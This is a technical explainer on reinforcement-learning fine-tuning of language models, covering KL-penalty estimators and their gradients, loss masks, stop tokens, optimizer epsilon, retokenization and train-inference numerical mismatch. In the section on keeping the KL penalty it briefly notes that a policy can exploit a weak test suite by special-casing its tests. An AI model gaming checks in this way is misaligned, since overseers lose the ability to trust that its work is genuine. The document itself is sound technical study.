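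$k_1$ follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. It is unbiased, but it is negative for every token to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the policy does. $k_3$ adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages to zero over samples from the policy, so $k_3$ is unbiased too. $k_3$ is never negative, because $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, to which the policy assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the reference model assigns (0.9, 0.1). The ratios of reference to policy probability are 1.8 and 0.2, and the true KL is 0.511.

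| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| $k_3$ | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that AlpacaFarm, an early RL codebase, replaces negative values of $k_1$ with zero, which makes the estimate less noisy but biased. In the example, this biased estimate would average 0.805.

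Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the two distributions were nearly identical, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. The bias of $k_2$ was 0.2% for that pair but 25% for a pair that was further apart. He concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better, but its standard deviation can be higher than that of $k_1$ when the policy is much narrower than the reference. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests such a case, with a true KL of 1.134. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, the standard deviation of $k_1$ stayed near 0.7, while that of $k_3$ ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. $k_3$ varied this much because the narrow policy almost never samples the regions where $r$ is enormous, and a single such sample dominates the average.

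### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Schulman's post is about measuring the KL. Many programmers took his best estimator, added it to the loss and let automatic differentiation do the rest, and for that use the ranking changes. The policy's weights affect the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, by changing its value on a given sample and by changing which samples the policy draws:

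$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$$

Differentiating $k$ on stored rollouts gives only the first part. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this means for each estimator on on-policy data:

- The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, because the reference model is frozen. Its average is zero, so the penalty does nothing except add noise.
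- The gradient of $k_2$ is $-\log r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Its average is exactly the gradient of the intended KL, although $k_2$ is the one estimator with the wrong value.
- The gradient of $k_3$ is $(1 - r)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The 1 averages out, and multiplying by $r$ turns an average over the policy's samples into one over the reference model's. What remains is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, the KL in the opposite direction.

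In the two-token example, suppose that increasing a single weight raises the log-odds of the first token. The correct gradient of the penalty with respect to that weight is −0.549, so minimizing the penalty makes the first token more likely.

| Estimator | Differentiated as a loss | Used in the reward, not differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | −0.549 |
| $k_2$ | −0.549 | −0.281 |
| $k_3$ | −0.400 | −0.149 |

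The two columns show the two parts of the formula above. For $k_1$ and $k_3$, the parts add up to the correct gradient, so using either estimator in both places also works.

Papers name the two directions of the KL inconsistently. Most call the intended KL "reverse" and the other one "forward", but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the one that $k_3$ minimizes. Anyone implementing this from several papers needs to check the order of the arguments in each.

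Both KLs are smallest when the policy equals the reference model, but combined with a reward they lead to different policies. With rewards of 0 and 1 for the two tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the intended KL produces the unrewarded token 0.04% of the time. Under the opposite KL the figure is 9%, because that KL penalizes making a token rare when it is common under the reference model. The strength of the penalty also differs when the policy is far from the reference. For a token that the policy makes 100 times as likely as the reference does, $k_2$ multiplies the gradient by 4.6 and $k_3$ by 0.99. When the token is 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99. So $k_3$ barely restrains a policy that overuses a token, and it occasionally produces a huge update.

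In language generation, each token also affects the text that follows. Suppose both models give an opening word the same probability but give very different probabilities to the text after it. The full gradient makes that opening word less likely, whereas a loss summed over separate tokens gives it no gradient, even with $k_2$. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* proves that $k_2$ as a loss is equivalent to $k_1$ in the reward, but it treats the whole answer as one action, so the proof doesn't cover the usual token-by-token loss.

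### How much the wrong gradient matters in training

The effect depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 MATH problems with $\beta = 0.001$. The correct gradient and the $k_3$ loss reached about the same reward at a given KL, presumably because they point in nearly the same direction when the models are close. They then had the 8B model imitate a 70B model by minimizing the KL alone, starting from a large gap. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while the $k_3$ loss made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL even faster.

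*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 7,300 problems, using one update per batch and $\beta = 0.5$. The curves for the $k_1$ loss were nearly indistinguishable from those with no penalty. In a 7B model, the $k_1$ run suddenly moved further from the reference model late in training. This fits the theory, because differentiating $\beta k_1$ amounts to subtracting $\beta$ from every token's advantage, which has no effect on average but makes each update noisier.

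Of the other two, $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference and gave steadier rewards, while $k_3$ sometimes had higher accuracy in the early and middle phases at 7B. The paper counts this in favour of $k_2$. However, both runs used the same $\beta$, and $k_3$ restrains the policy less at a given $\beta$, so the comparison can't show whether the results come from a wrong gradient direction or a weaker penalty. The difference is larger in diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable only with $k_2$. With $k_1$, the estimated KL fell below zero and the gradient grew uncontrollably.

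Later work mostly confirms the derivation and fixes the code. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three gradients. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) defines the hybrid $k_3{+}$ as $k_2 - \mathrm{sg}(k_2) + \mathrm{sg}(k_3)$, where sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity as constant during differentiation. The logged value is therefore $k_3$, but the gradient is that of $k_2$.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

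The older approach, common with PPO, subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. GRPO popularized a separate loss term that uses $k_3$. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimators in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five answers per prompt and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

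| Configuration | Gradient on on-policy data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ as a loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ as a loss | Opposite KL, token by token | Stable |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the collapse occurred at every $\beta$. Shah and colleagues attribute it to bias and variance, but the two-token example suggests a more specific mechanism. If the policy has drifted to (0.1, 0.9), $k_3$ is 5.8 for the first token and 1.3 for the second. The first token gets the larger penalty even though the reference model prefers it, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model.

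Of the two stable configurations, $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative gains for Qwen were 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, they were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the science questions. Final scores were averages over three seeds. In a shorter run on Qwen, using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss also beat using it only in the loss, which supports the view that the gradient is responsible. Still, Shah and colleagues could not explain the gap from the policy's entropy or its distance from the reference, and they say it needs more analysis.

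These runs used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which don't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so moving the penalty into the reward has a side effect there that the runs could not show. When all answers in a group are correct, the division inflates differences in the penalty, however small $\beta$ is, just as it inflates small bonuses. The division doesn't rescale a penalty that is kept as a separate loss term.

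Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward. In verl, the user has to turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, the user has to set `kl_estimator` to `k1` and leave `use_kl_loss` off. Turning `use_kl_loss` on would put $k_1$ in the loss instead, where it has no effect on average.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Most recent runs keep $\beta$ constant, but its value ranges from 0.001 to 1 in the experiments above. These values aren't comparable across codebases. A KL penalty in the reward usually adds up over the tokens of the answer. A KL of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 1, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer.

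An adaptive coefficient aims for a chosen KL instead. A common rule is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + K\,\mathrm{clip}\big(d/d^* - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\big)\right)$$

where $d$ is the measured KL, $d^*$ the target and $K$ a small constant such as 0.1. If the KL is twice the target, $\beta$ rises by 2% per update. This spares the developer from guessing $\beta$, but someone still has to choose the target, and a slow controller can lag behind a policy that moves quickly.

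One estimator may not suit both the controller, which needs an accurate KL value, and the loss, which needs an accurate gradient. With $k_2$, the controller would receive a value of 0.734 in the two-token example and raise $\beta$ too far. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* also advises updating $\beta$ outside the differentiated code and keeping it separate from advantage normalization.

### Off-policy data

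All of these results assume that the current policy produced the samples. Suppose instead that an older policy with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) sampled the tokens, while the current policy is still (0.5, 0.5). Without any correction, the estimates and loss gradients become:

| Estimator | Average (true KL 0.511) | Loss gradient (correct −0.549) |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.291 | +0.100 |
| $k_2$ | 0.622 | −0.498 |
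| $k_3$ | 0.451 | −0.400 |

The $k_1$ loss is no longer harmless on average, and here it pushes the policy away from the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that $k_2$ generally has the smallest gradient bias of the three. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, $k_3$ is still never negative but estimates neither KL. A KL curve that looks healthy is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is correct.

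The remedy is to weight each term by the importance ratio. PPO does this automatically for a penalty inside the reward, subject to clipping. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* describes omitting the ratio as a common error in code with a separate KL loss. Shah and colleagues credit *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) with the fix of multiplying $k_1$ or $k_3$ by the token's importance ratio in the loss. If the code also differentiates the ratio, this fix restores the missing second part of the gradient, even on on-policy data. The fix corrects only the token-level KL. Correcting for whole answers requires the product of all their token ratios, which can become very large. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000.

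*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows when a pipeline can omit that product. At the optimal policy, $R - \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every answer. In the earlier example with rewards 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.77 for both tokens. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives zero for every answer, whichever policy sampled it, so updates leave the optimal policy unchanged. This requires the log-ratio to be in the reward, and it doesn't guarantee that updates will move other policies toward the optimum.

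### Whether to keep the penalty

With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gave a one-in-a-million answer with reward 1 a probability of only 2%. That limit helps when a reward model has overrated nonsense, but when a checker has confirmed that the answer is correct, the limit stops the policy from learning something rare and useful.

*DAPO* drops the penalty for this second case to let the policy explore further from its starting point. This also saves the reference model's memory, about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters, and an extra pass over every rollout. On-policy experiments by Shah and colleagues mostly support dropping the penalty. Raising $\beta$ lowered scores in both stable configurations, and when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict program inputs and outputs, the run without a penalty did best.

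Their off-policy runs suggest the opposite. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with $\beta = 0.005$ and generation running well ahead of training. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ as a loss. The rewards were checkable here too, so the penalty's benefit did not come from compensating for a flawed reward model. Checkers can also be flawed, however, and a policy can exploit a weak test suite by learning to special-case its tests, just as it can exploit the errors of a reward model.

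The case for keeping the penalty is much stronger with a learned reward model, because the reward becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. For short on-policy runs with a sound checker, dropping the penalty looks reasonable. For long runs, a middle course is to replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* reports that ProRL, a method for prolonged training, does this with a $k_2$ loss and avoids the drop in performance that led others to remove the penalty. Each replacement lets the policy drift further from the original model, so with a learned reward model it weakens the protection that the penalty provides.

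## Tokens, masks, stopping rules and optimizer settings

Papers usually give the objective and the value of $\beta$. They seldom state which side of a prompt to pad, what reward an unfinished answer gets, or which epsilon the optimizer uses, so programmers look for these settings in other people's code. Two reproductions of early OpenAI work list settings found in that code.

### Two reproductions of OpenAI's PPO pipelines

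Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code for RL from human feedback. The team first ran the original code, which worked only on eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, and recorded its metrics. Their PyTorch version produced nearly identical learning curves on two tasks, which rewarded positive and descriptive writing. They did not try to fully reproduce OpenAI's summarization results. One run took almost four days at $31 an hour, and although the reward rose, the policy did not learn the copying behaviour OpenAI had described.

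In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on four seeds each. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate one at each stage. They reproduced the way OpenAI's results changed with model size, but not its individual curves. Larger models wrote better summaries, and those from the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of comparisons with human-written ones, as judged by GPT-3.5. This somewhat overstates the policy's quality, because its summaries were longer and the win rate rose with length.

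A pipeline can follow every item on the list and still produce a bad policy, as two of the 1B runs did. They reached a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some summaries consisted of words run together without spaces. The likely cause is the 1B reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons.

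Both lists are better evidence of what OpenAI's code did than of which details matter, because neither study switched off each detail in turn. The 2023 team measured the effect of the optimizer and informally tested the sampling temperature. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which made summaries shorter but did not change their quality at a given length. A faithful copy can also reproduce mistakes. For example, OpenAI's code gave each GPU process its own random seed for sampling but shuffled the dataset with the same seed in every process, which Hugging Face took to be a bug.

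### Padding and position indices

GPUs process a batch as a rectangular array, so the pipeline fills short rows with padding tokens. During generation, the padding has to go on the left because the engine adds each new token at the right end of the row. If the padding were on the right, the model would have to continue from padding tokens. Huang and colleagues padded on the right for training on finished text.

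An attention mask marks which tokens are padding. The GRPO trainer in TRL once left it out when computing logits, the scores that become probabilities. Without the mask, the log-probability of an answer can depend on how much padding its row contains. andyl98 (2025) added the mask in *Fix Attention Masking in GRPO* and called the omission "small yet dangerous".

The model also needs the position of each real token. If a row holds one prompt token, two padding tokens and three answer tokens, counting padding tokens too gives the answer positions 3, 4 and 5, which leaves a gap after the prompt at position 0. OpenAI's code assigned the row positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the real tokens were at 0, 1, 2 and 3. With left padding, counting the padding shifts every real token by the same amount. That changes the output of GPT-2, which learned a separate vector for each position, but hardly affects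 models that encode only the distance between tokens.

Applying the correction twice can do harm. The generation function in the Hugging Face library already adjusts positions for padding, and generation collapsed when the 2023 team also passed in their own positions. Their code therefore supplies positions when it computes log-probabilities but not when it samples.

### Which tokens enter the loss

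The policy-gradient loss should include only tokens that the policy sampled. The policy didn't choose the tokens in the prompt or in tool outputs, so training shouldn't reward or punish it for them. If the loss includes tool output from a successful rollout, training makes the policy more likely to write such output itself, which can teach it to invent search results.

The pipeline marks each token with a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 otherwise, then multiplies the token losses by this mask. For a prompt of two tokens, a tool call of three, a tool result of two and a final answer of two, the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Nothing predicts the first token, so the nine tokens have only eight log-probabilities, and the code has to drop the first entry of the mask. If it drops the last entry instead, the shapes still match, but the loss leaves out the first token of each model turn and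 includes the first token of the tool result.

Many pipelines build this mask from the chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into one string and labels each speaker. Hugging Face warns in its TRL documentation that most templates lack the markers needed to find the assistant's tokens, so users may have to change the template before they can run supervised training on those tokens alone.

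Some methods deliberately train on tool output. *ECHO*, a method from Microsoft, adds an ordinary prediction loss on the environment's output, with a weight of 0.05 and no advantage term, so that the model learns what its commands do. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a log of attempts to rerun published recipes, compared ECHO with plain GRPO on terminal tasks. At step 14, the ECHO model solved 27.9% of tasks on the first attempt and the GRPO model solved 24.2%. The ECHO run crashed at step 23, so this is the only point of comparison.

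### Ending an answer

A model has to learn to end its answers by producing an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. GPT-2 and similar models have no padding token, so many programmers use the EOS token for padding. The supervised loss masks out padding, so it also masks out the real EOS token, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues advise adding a separate padding token. *Learning to generate EOS tokens* (vwxyzjn) describes another cause of the same failure, which is that TRL's supervised trainer might not append an EOS token to the training examples.

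Many chat models end each turn with a different token from the one that ended documents in pre-training, so the tokenizer, the model's configuration and the generation engine must all use the same stop token. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a TRL function that copies a chat template from another model and sets the matching EOS token in both the tokenizer and the model. AI agents that build RL pipelines have also left these settings wrong.

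EOS handling also affects the reward. A reward model outputs a score at every token, but only the final score is trained. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the last four tokens of a summary scored −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, and only the 0.65, at the EOS token, was meaningful. Their code finds this score by locating the first padding token after the answer and going back one token. If padding and EOS are the same token, the code locates the EOS token instead, goes back to the question mark before it and returns 0.24.

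An answer without an EOS token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed −1, as they suspect OpenAI did. The 2019 code similarly gave −1 to any text with no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. A score of −1 is not a penalty if finished answers score lower. Two finished summaries from Huang and colleagues' 1B SFT model did score lower, at −3.4 and −4.0 under the 6.9B reward model, but their trained policies still learned to stop.

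With a verifiable reward, an unfinished answer normally gets 0, like a wrong one, because it has no final result to check. *DAPO* leaves such answers out of the loss because their reasoning may have been sound but too long. Either way, the pipeline has to record why generation stopped. Code that appends an EOS token to every answer makes truncated answers look complete and trains the policy on a token it did not generate.

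Multi-turn rollouts need extra stopping rules because the engine must stop generating as soon as the model finishes a tool request, so that the tool can run. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* documents a stopping failure in slime, an open-source RL package. It occurred in a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B with Search-R1, a recipe in which the policy writes a query between search tags and gets documents back.

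The generation engine, SGLang, had no instruction to stop at the closing search or answer tag, so it kept writing. The pipeline appended the surplus text to the rollout and marked it with a 1 in the loss mask. As a result, the arrays of tokens and log-probabilities no longer lined up with the turns, and a validity check failed. The fix was to add both closing tags to the list of stop strings. The bug is described in the log as the kind that quietly limits a run, but the log contains no comparison of runs with and without the fix, so the size of the damage is unknown.

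vLLM 0.9.0 removed the matched stop string from the text it returned unless the user set `include_stop_str_in_output`. If a pipeline used the closing search tag as a stop string and built the next prompt from the returned text, that prompt would contain an opening tag with no closing one. The slime configuration already kept the closing tag.

### Dropout and sampling temperature

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training to prevent overfitting, so two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities. A difference of 0.2 for one token makes its importance ratio 1.22, which exceeds the usual clipping limit before the policy has learned anything. The KL estimate is also wrong, because a policy identical to the reference model appears to differ from it. Both reproductions switched dropout off, and Hugging Face's GRPO trainer in TRL imports a function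 for doing so.

Omitting the temperature in training causes a more persistent error. The generation engine divides the logits by the temperature before sampling, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, which Huang and colleagues used, two tokens with model probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 are sampled with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. If the training engine omits the division, the first importance ratios are 0.91 and 1.31 instead of 1.

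A programmer who prints those ratios will notice the omission. But if the training engine computes both the old and the new log-probabilities, the omission cancels out of the ratios, as the missing one-place shift does, even though the update still uses the wrong distribution. When the 2023 team informally tested training without the division, the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

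Dividing the logits by the same temperature in every pass that computes log-probabilities fixes this problem. Filters that exclude unlikely tokens from sampling cause the same problem, which OpenAI's 2019 code avoided by sampling from the whole vocabulary. Reading the probabilities from the generation engine doesn't automatically help. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that vLLM's v1 engine could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, so they patched it to do so.

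### Adam's epsilon

Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It divides one by the root of the other, so that weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. At step $t$, with learning rate $\alpha$, it subtracts

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v} + e}$$

from the weight. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and are unrelated to the KL coefficient. The small number $e$ prevents division by zero. In TensorFlow it equals the epsilon that the user sets, but in PyTorch it equals epsilon times $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the common value $\beta_2 = 0.999$, that factor is 0.03 at the first step and 0.8 by step 1,000.

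If a weight's first gradient is 0.00001 and epsilon is also 0.00001, PyTorch moves the weight by half the learning rate and TensorFlow moves it by 3% of the learning rate, a 16-fold difference. With PyTorch's default epsilon of 0.00000001, the weight moves by almost the full learning rate.

The 2023 team replayed OpenAI's recorded prompts, answers and rewards through both versions, and through a PyTorch optimizer rewritten to follow TensorFlow's formula. After two epochs the policies differed as follows:

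| Quantity | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | Rewritten Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

This is the best-controlled result in either checklist, because the data were fixed and the rewritten optimizer nearly restored the original numbers. Over whole runs, performance was about the same with the small GPT-2, but with the larger GPT-2 XL the PyTorch version produced spikes, and in one seed the KL reached 17.5. Both formulas are correct, and the problem comes from copying a value of epsilon from one library to the other.

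Epsilon also affects whether rescaling the loss changes Adam's updates. Adam cancels a constant factor only while gradients are much larger than epsilon. If epsilon is 0.00001, a weight in PyTorch whose first gradient is 0.001 moves by 99% of the learning rate. Dividing the loss by 1,000 reduces that to 9%. Switching to an averaging formula with a large fixed denominator may therefore slow learning even if the learning rate stays the same. Correct settings also don't help if the optimizer receives the wrong gradient, as happened with a bug in DeepSpeed.

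### Retokenization

Models work on token IDs, whereas tools and most agent software work on text. A multi-turn pipeline therefore decodes each model turn to check for a tool call. If it then stores the conversation as text and re-encodes all of it for the next turn and again for training, the new tokens can differ from the ones the policy sampled.

LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives an example in which a model samples "Hel" and then "lo". Decoding gives "Hello", which the tokenizer then encodes as a single token. Suppose the policy had given "Hel" a probability of 0.01 and "lo" after it 0.9, so that the sampled pair had a probability of 0.009. If the policy gave the single token a probability of 0.95, the trainer would be adjusting a nearly certain token instead of the unlikely pair that was sampled. Every later token would also have a slightly different context.

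vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* points out that importance ratios for single tokens can't correct this. A ratio compares two probabilities of the same token after the same text, and here even the number of tokens may have changed.

Tool calls add further differences because the software typically parses each call into a data structure and later writes it out again. This can turn `{"cmd":"ls"}` into `{"cmd": "ls"}`, which works the same way but has different tokens. Some parsers also repair invalid JSON, according to vLLM. The policy then gets credit for a correct call that it never wrote, so training can't remove the error.

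The default chat templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from every turn before the last user message. That suits a chat, but the agent software Terminus-2 returns terminal output as user messages, so the reasoning behind each command would be deleted once its output came back. LMSYS avoids this in Miles, its RL framework, with modified templates that keep the reasoning, but a policy trained this way may perform differently if developers later deploy it with the original template.

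The usual remedy is to carry the sampled token numbers through to training. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states the rule as never encoding again what the pipeline has decoded. The procedure is:

1. Put the prompt's tokens in a buffer, with a 0 for each in the loss mask.
2. Sample a turn and append its tokens exactly as sampled, each with a 1.
3. Decode a copy to find the tool call, run the tool and discard the decoded copy.
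4. Encode the tool's reply, append it with zeros and sample again.

The mask is built from the same records, without searching the finished text for speaker markers. This requires a generation engine that returns token IDs. vLLM has returned them through its chat interface since version 0.10.2 if the request sets `return_token_ids`.

Step 4 still needs the chat template to put the right markers around the tool's reply. Hugging Face renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool reply and takes the difference, which works only if the longer version begins with exactly the tokens of the shorter one. Of 19 model families tested, only Qwen3 failed. Its template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call if that turn is the last in the conversation. Once the tool's reply is added, the turn is no longer last, so the block disappears and the difference contains the wrong tokens. Hugging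 Face's method works again if one condition in the template is changed so that the block always appears.

Errors can also occur where one turn joins the next. Qwen3 stops generating at its end-of-turn token, but its template puts a newline after that token. The buffer therefore lacks a newline that the model would normally see, so Miles inserts it. GLM-4.7 stops by generating the marker for the next speaker, which may not match the kind of message the software sends next. Miles replaces the marker and sets its mask to 0.

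LMSYS checks each finished buffer against a fresh rendering of the whole conversation. Comparing every token would raise false alarms when the same text is split differently, such as "Hel" and "lo" for "Hello", so the check compares the speaker markers as tokens and the passages between them as text. It allows differences in the model's own turns, which may be untidy, but treats any difference elsewhere as a bug.

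A single buffer can't represent a rollout in which the software rewrites earlier turns, for instance by replacing 50 of them with a summary when the context fills up. Hugging Face says the training objective is undefined in this case, and suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt with a mask of 0. This can leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands.

This claim is too strong, because each call to the model had a definite prompt and answer. A pipeline can store every call as its own training example, as Microsoft's Agent Lightning does. The policy gradient is then well defined for every sampled token, even if the history changed between calls. This takes more computation, because the trainer processes the shared history again for each call. For coding tasks with 30 to 50 turns, LMSYS says that joining the turns into a single sequence reduces computation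 by about a factor of ten. A pipeline might therefore reasonably join turns where the history is intact and start a new example after each rewrite.

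## Numerical mismatch between the generation and training engines

Even if a pipeline passes the sampled tokens to training unchanged, the generation and training engines can assign those tokens different probabilities under the same weights. The difference is tiny for most tokens, but it has made some runs collapse after hundreds of steps of normal learning.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

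Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. Many pipelines run the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Near a number $x$, neighbouring bfloat16 values are

$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 |x| \rfloor - 7}$$

apart, where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Near 256, the spacing is 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, where the same effect is smaller.

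Near 20, a plausible size for a logit, representable numbers are 0.125 apart. A logit of 20.06 rounds to 20 and one of 20.07 rounds to 20.125, so rounding turns a difference of 0.01 into 0.125. An increase of 0.125 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by 1.13.

The engines add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Generation engines use kernels built to produce text quickly, and some of these don't work for training. Some kernels also add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so two identical runs can give different outputs.

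vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* explains that kernels for large batches mostly divide the work between requests, while kernels for small batches divide it within each request. The probabilities for one prompt can therefore also depend on how many other prompts the engine is handling at that moment.

Large models add another source of mismatch, because engines split each matrix multiplication across several GPUs and add up the pieces. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu et al., 2026) measured the gap on 512 prompts from the DAPO training set. The largest gap within an answer was greater when the two engines split the model more differently and when the answer was longer.

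Mixture-of-experts models can turn a rounding error into a much larger difference. For each token, a small router network scores many subnetworks, called experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.3001 and 0.3000, rounding can reverse their order and send the token through different weights in the two engines.

The gap between the two engines can be small on average but large at individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a case where Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that". The two engines' log-probabilities were nearly equal at most positions, but at "that", the training engine's most likely token, at 56%, was a colon followed by a blank line. In a separate run with a 1.7B model, the mean log-probability gap was small, but the largest gap in a batch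 could be close to 1, a probability ratio of about 2.7.

### How on-policy training becomes off-policy

Let $q_t$ be the generation engine's probability for a sampled token and $p_t$ the training engine's probability for it under the same weights. The policy gradient assumes that the pipeline samples from the distribution it differentiates. With two engines, the pipeline samples from $q$ but differentiates $\log p$, so the data are off-policy even before the first update.

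Suppose the training engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the generation engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first token then appears 20% more often than the formula assumes, so its advantage gets 20% too much weight. Subtracting a baseline also changes the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log p$ averages to zero only under samples from $p$.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the full importance ratio into two factors:

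$$\frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{q_t} = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t} \cdot \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The factor $p_t^{\text{new}}/p_t$ measures how far updates have moved the policy, and PPO's clipping limits it. The other factor, $w_t = p_t/q_t$, is the mismatch ratio. It would be 1 for every token if the engines matched exactly.

Per-token mismatch ratios multiply over an answer. If the two engines' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.001 per token in the same direction, the difference over 10,000 tokens is 10, and the ratio for the whole answer is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) or $e^{-10}$ (about 1/22,000), depending on the direction. Sampling over-represents tokens to which the generation engine gives a higher probability than the training engine does, so the ratio tends to be far below 1 for most long answers and very large for a few.

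### The collapses reported in 2025

In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe on 32 H100 GPUs, using vLLM for generation and FSDP for training. Training was unstable, and some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM but 0 in FSDP. They suspected that vLLM was causing the mismatch, so they patched it to correct the sampling probabilities it reported and to compute its last layer in 32-bit precision (float32). The patch reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it.

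In the 2026 lecture, Yao and colleagues compared fixes that change the objective, using PPO to train a 0.5B model on GSM8K:

- Having the training engine recompute the old log-probabilities, which verl and OpenRLHF did, could make the policy's entropy collapse, meaning that its answers lost their variety.
- Putting vLLM's probabilities straight into PPO's ratio meant that clipping could cut off tokens on the first update, before the policy had changed at all.
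- Multiplying the gradient by the uncapped mismatch ratio amplified its noise and made training unstable.

Only a capped version of that ratio, truncated importance sampling, worked consistently.

The mismatch didn't always matter. In a DAPO run with a 1.5B model, where the engines' probabilities were closer, truncation neither helped nor hurt. On GSM8K, an easy dataset for a 32B model, the effect may have been negligible.

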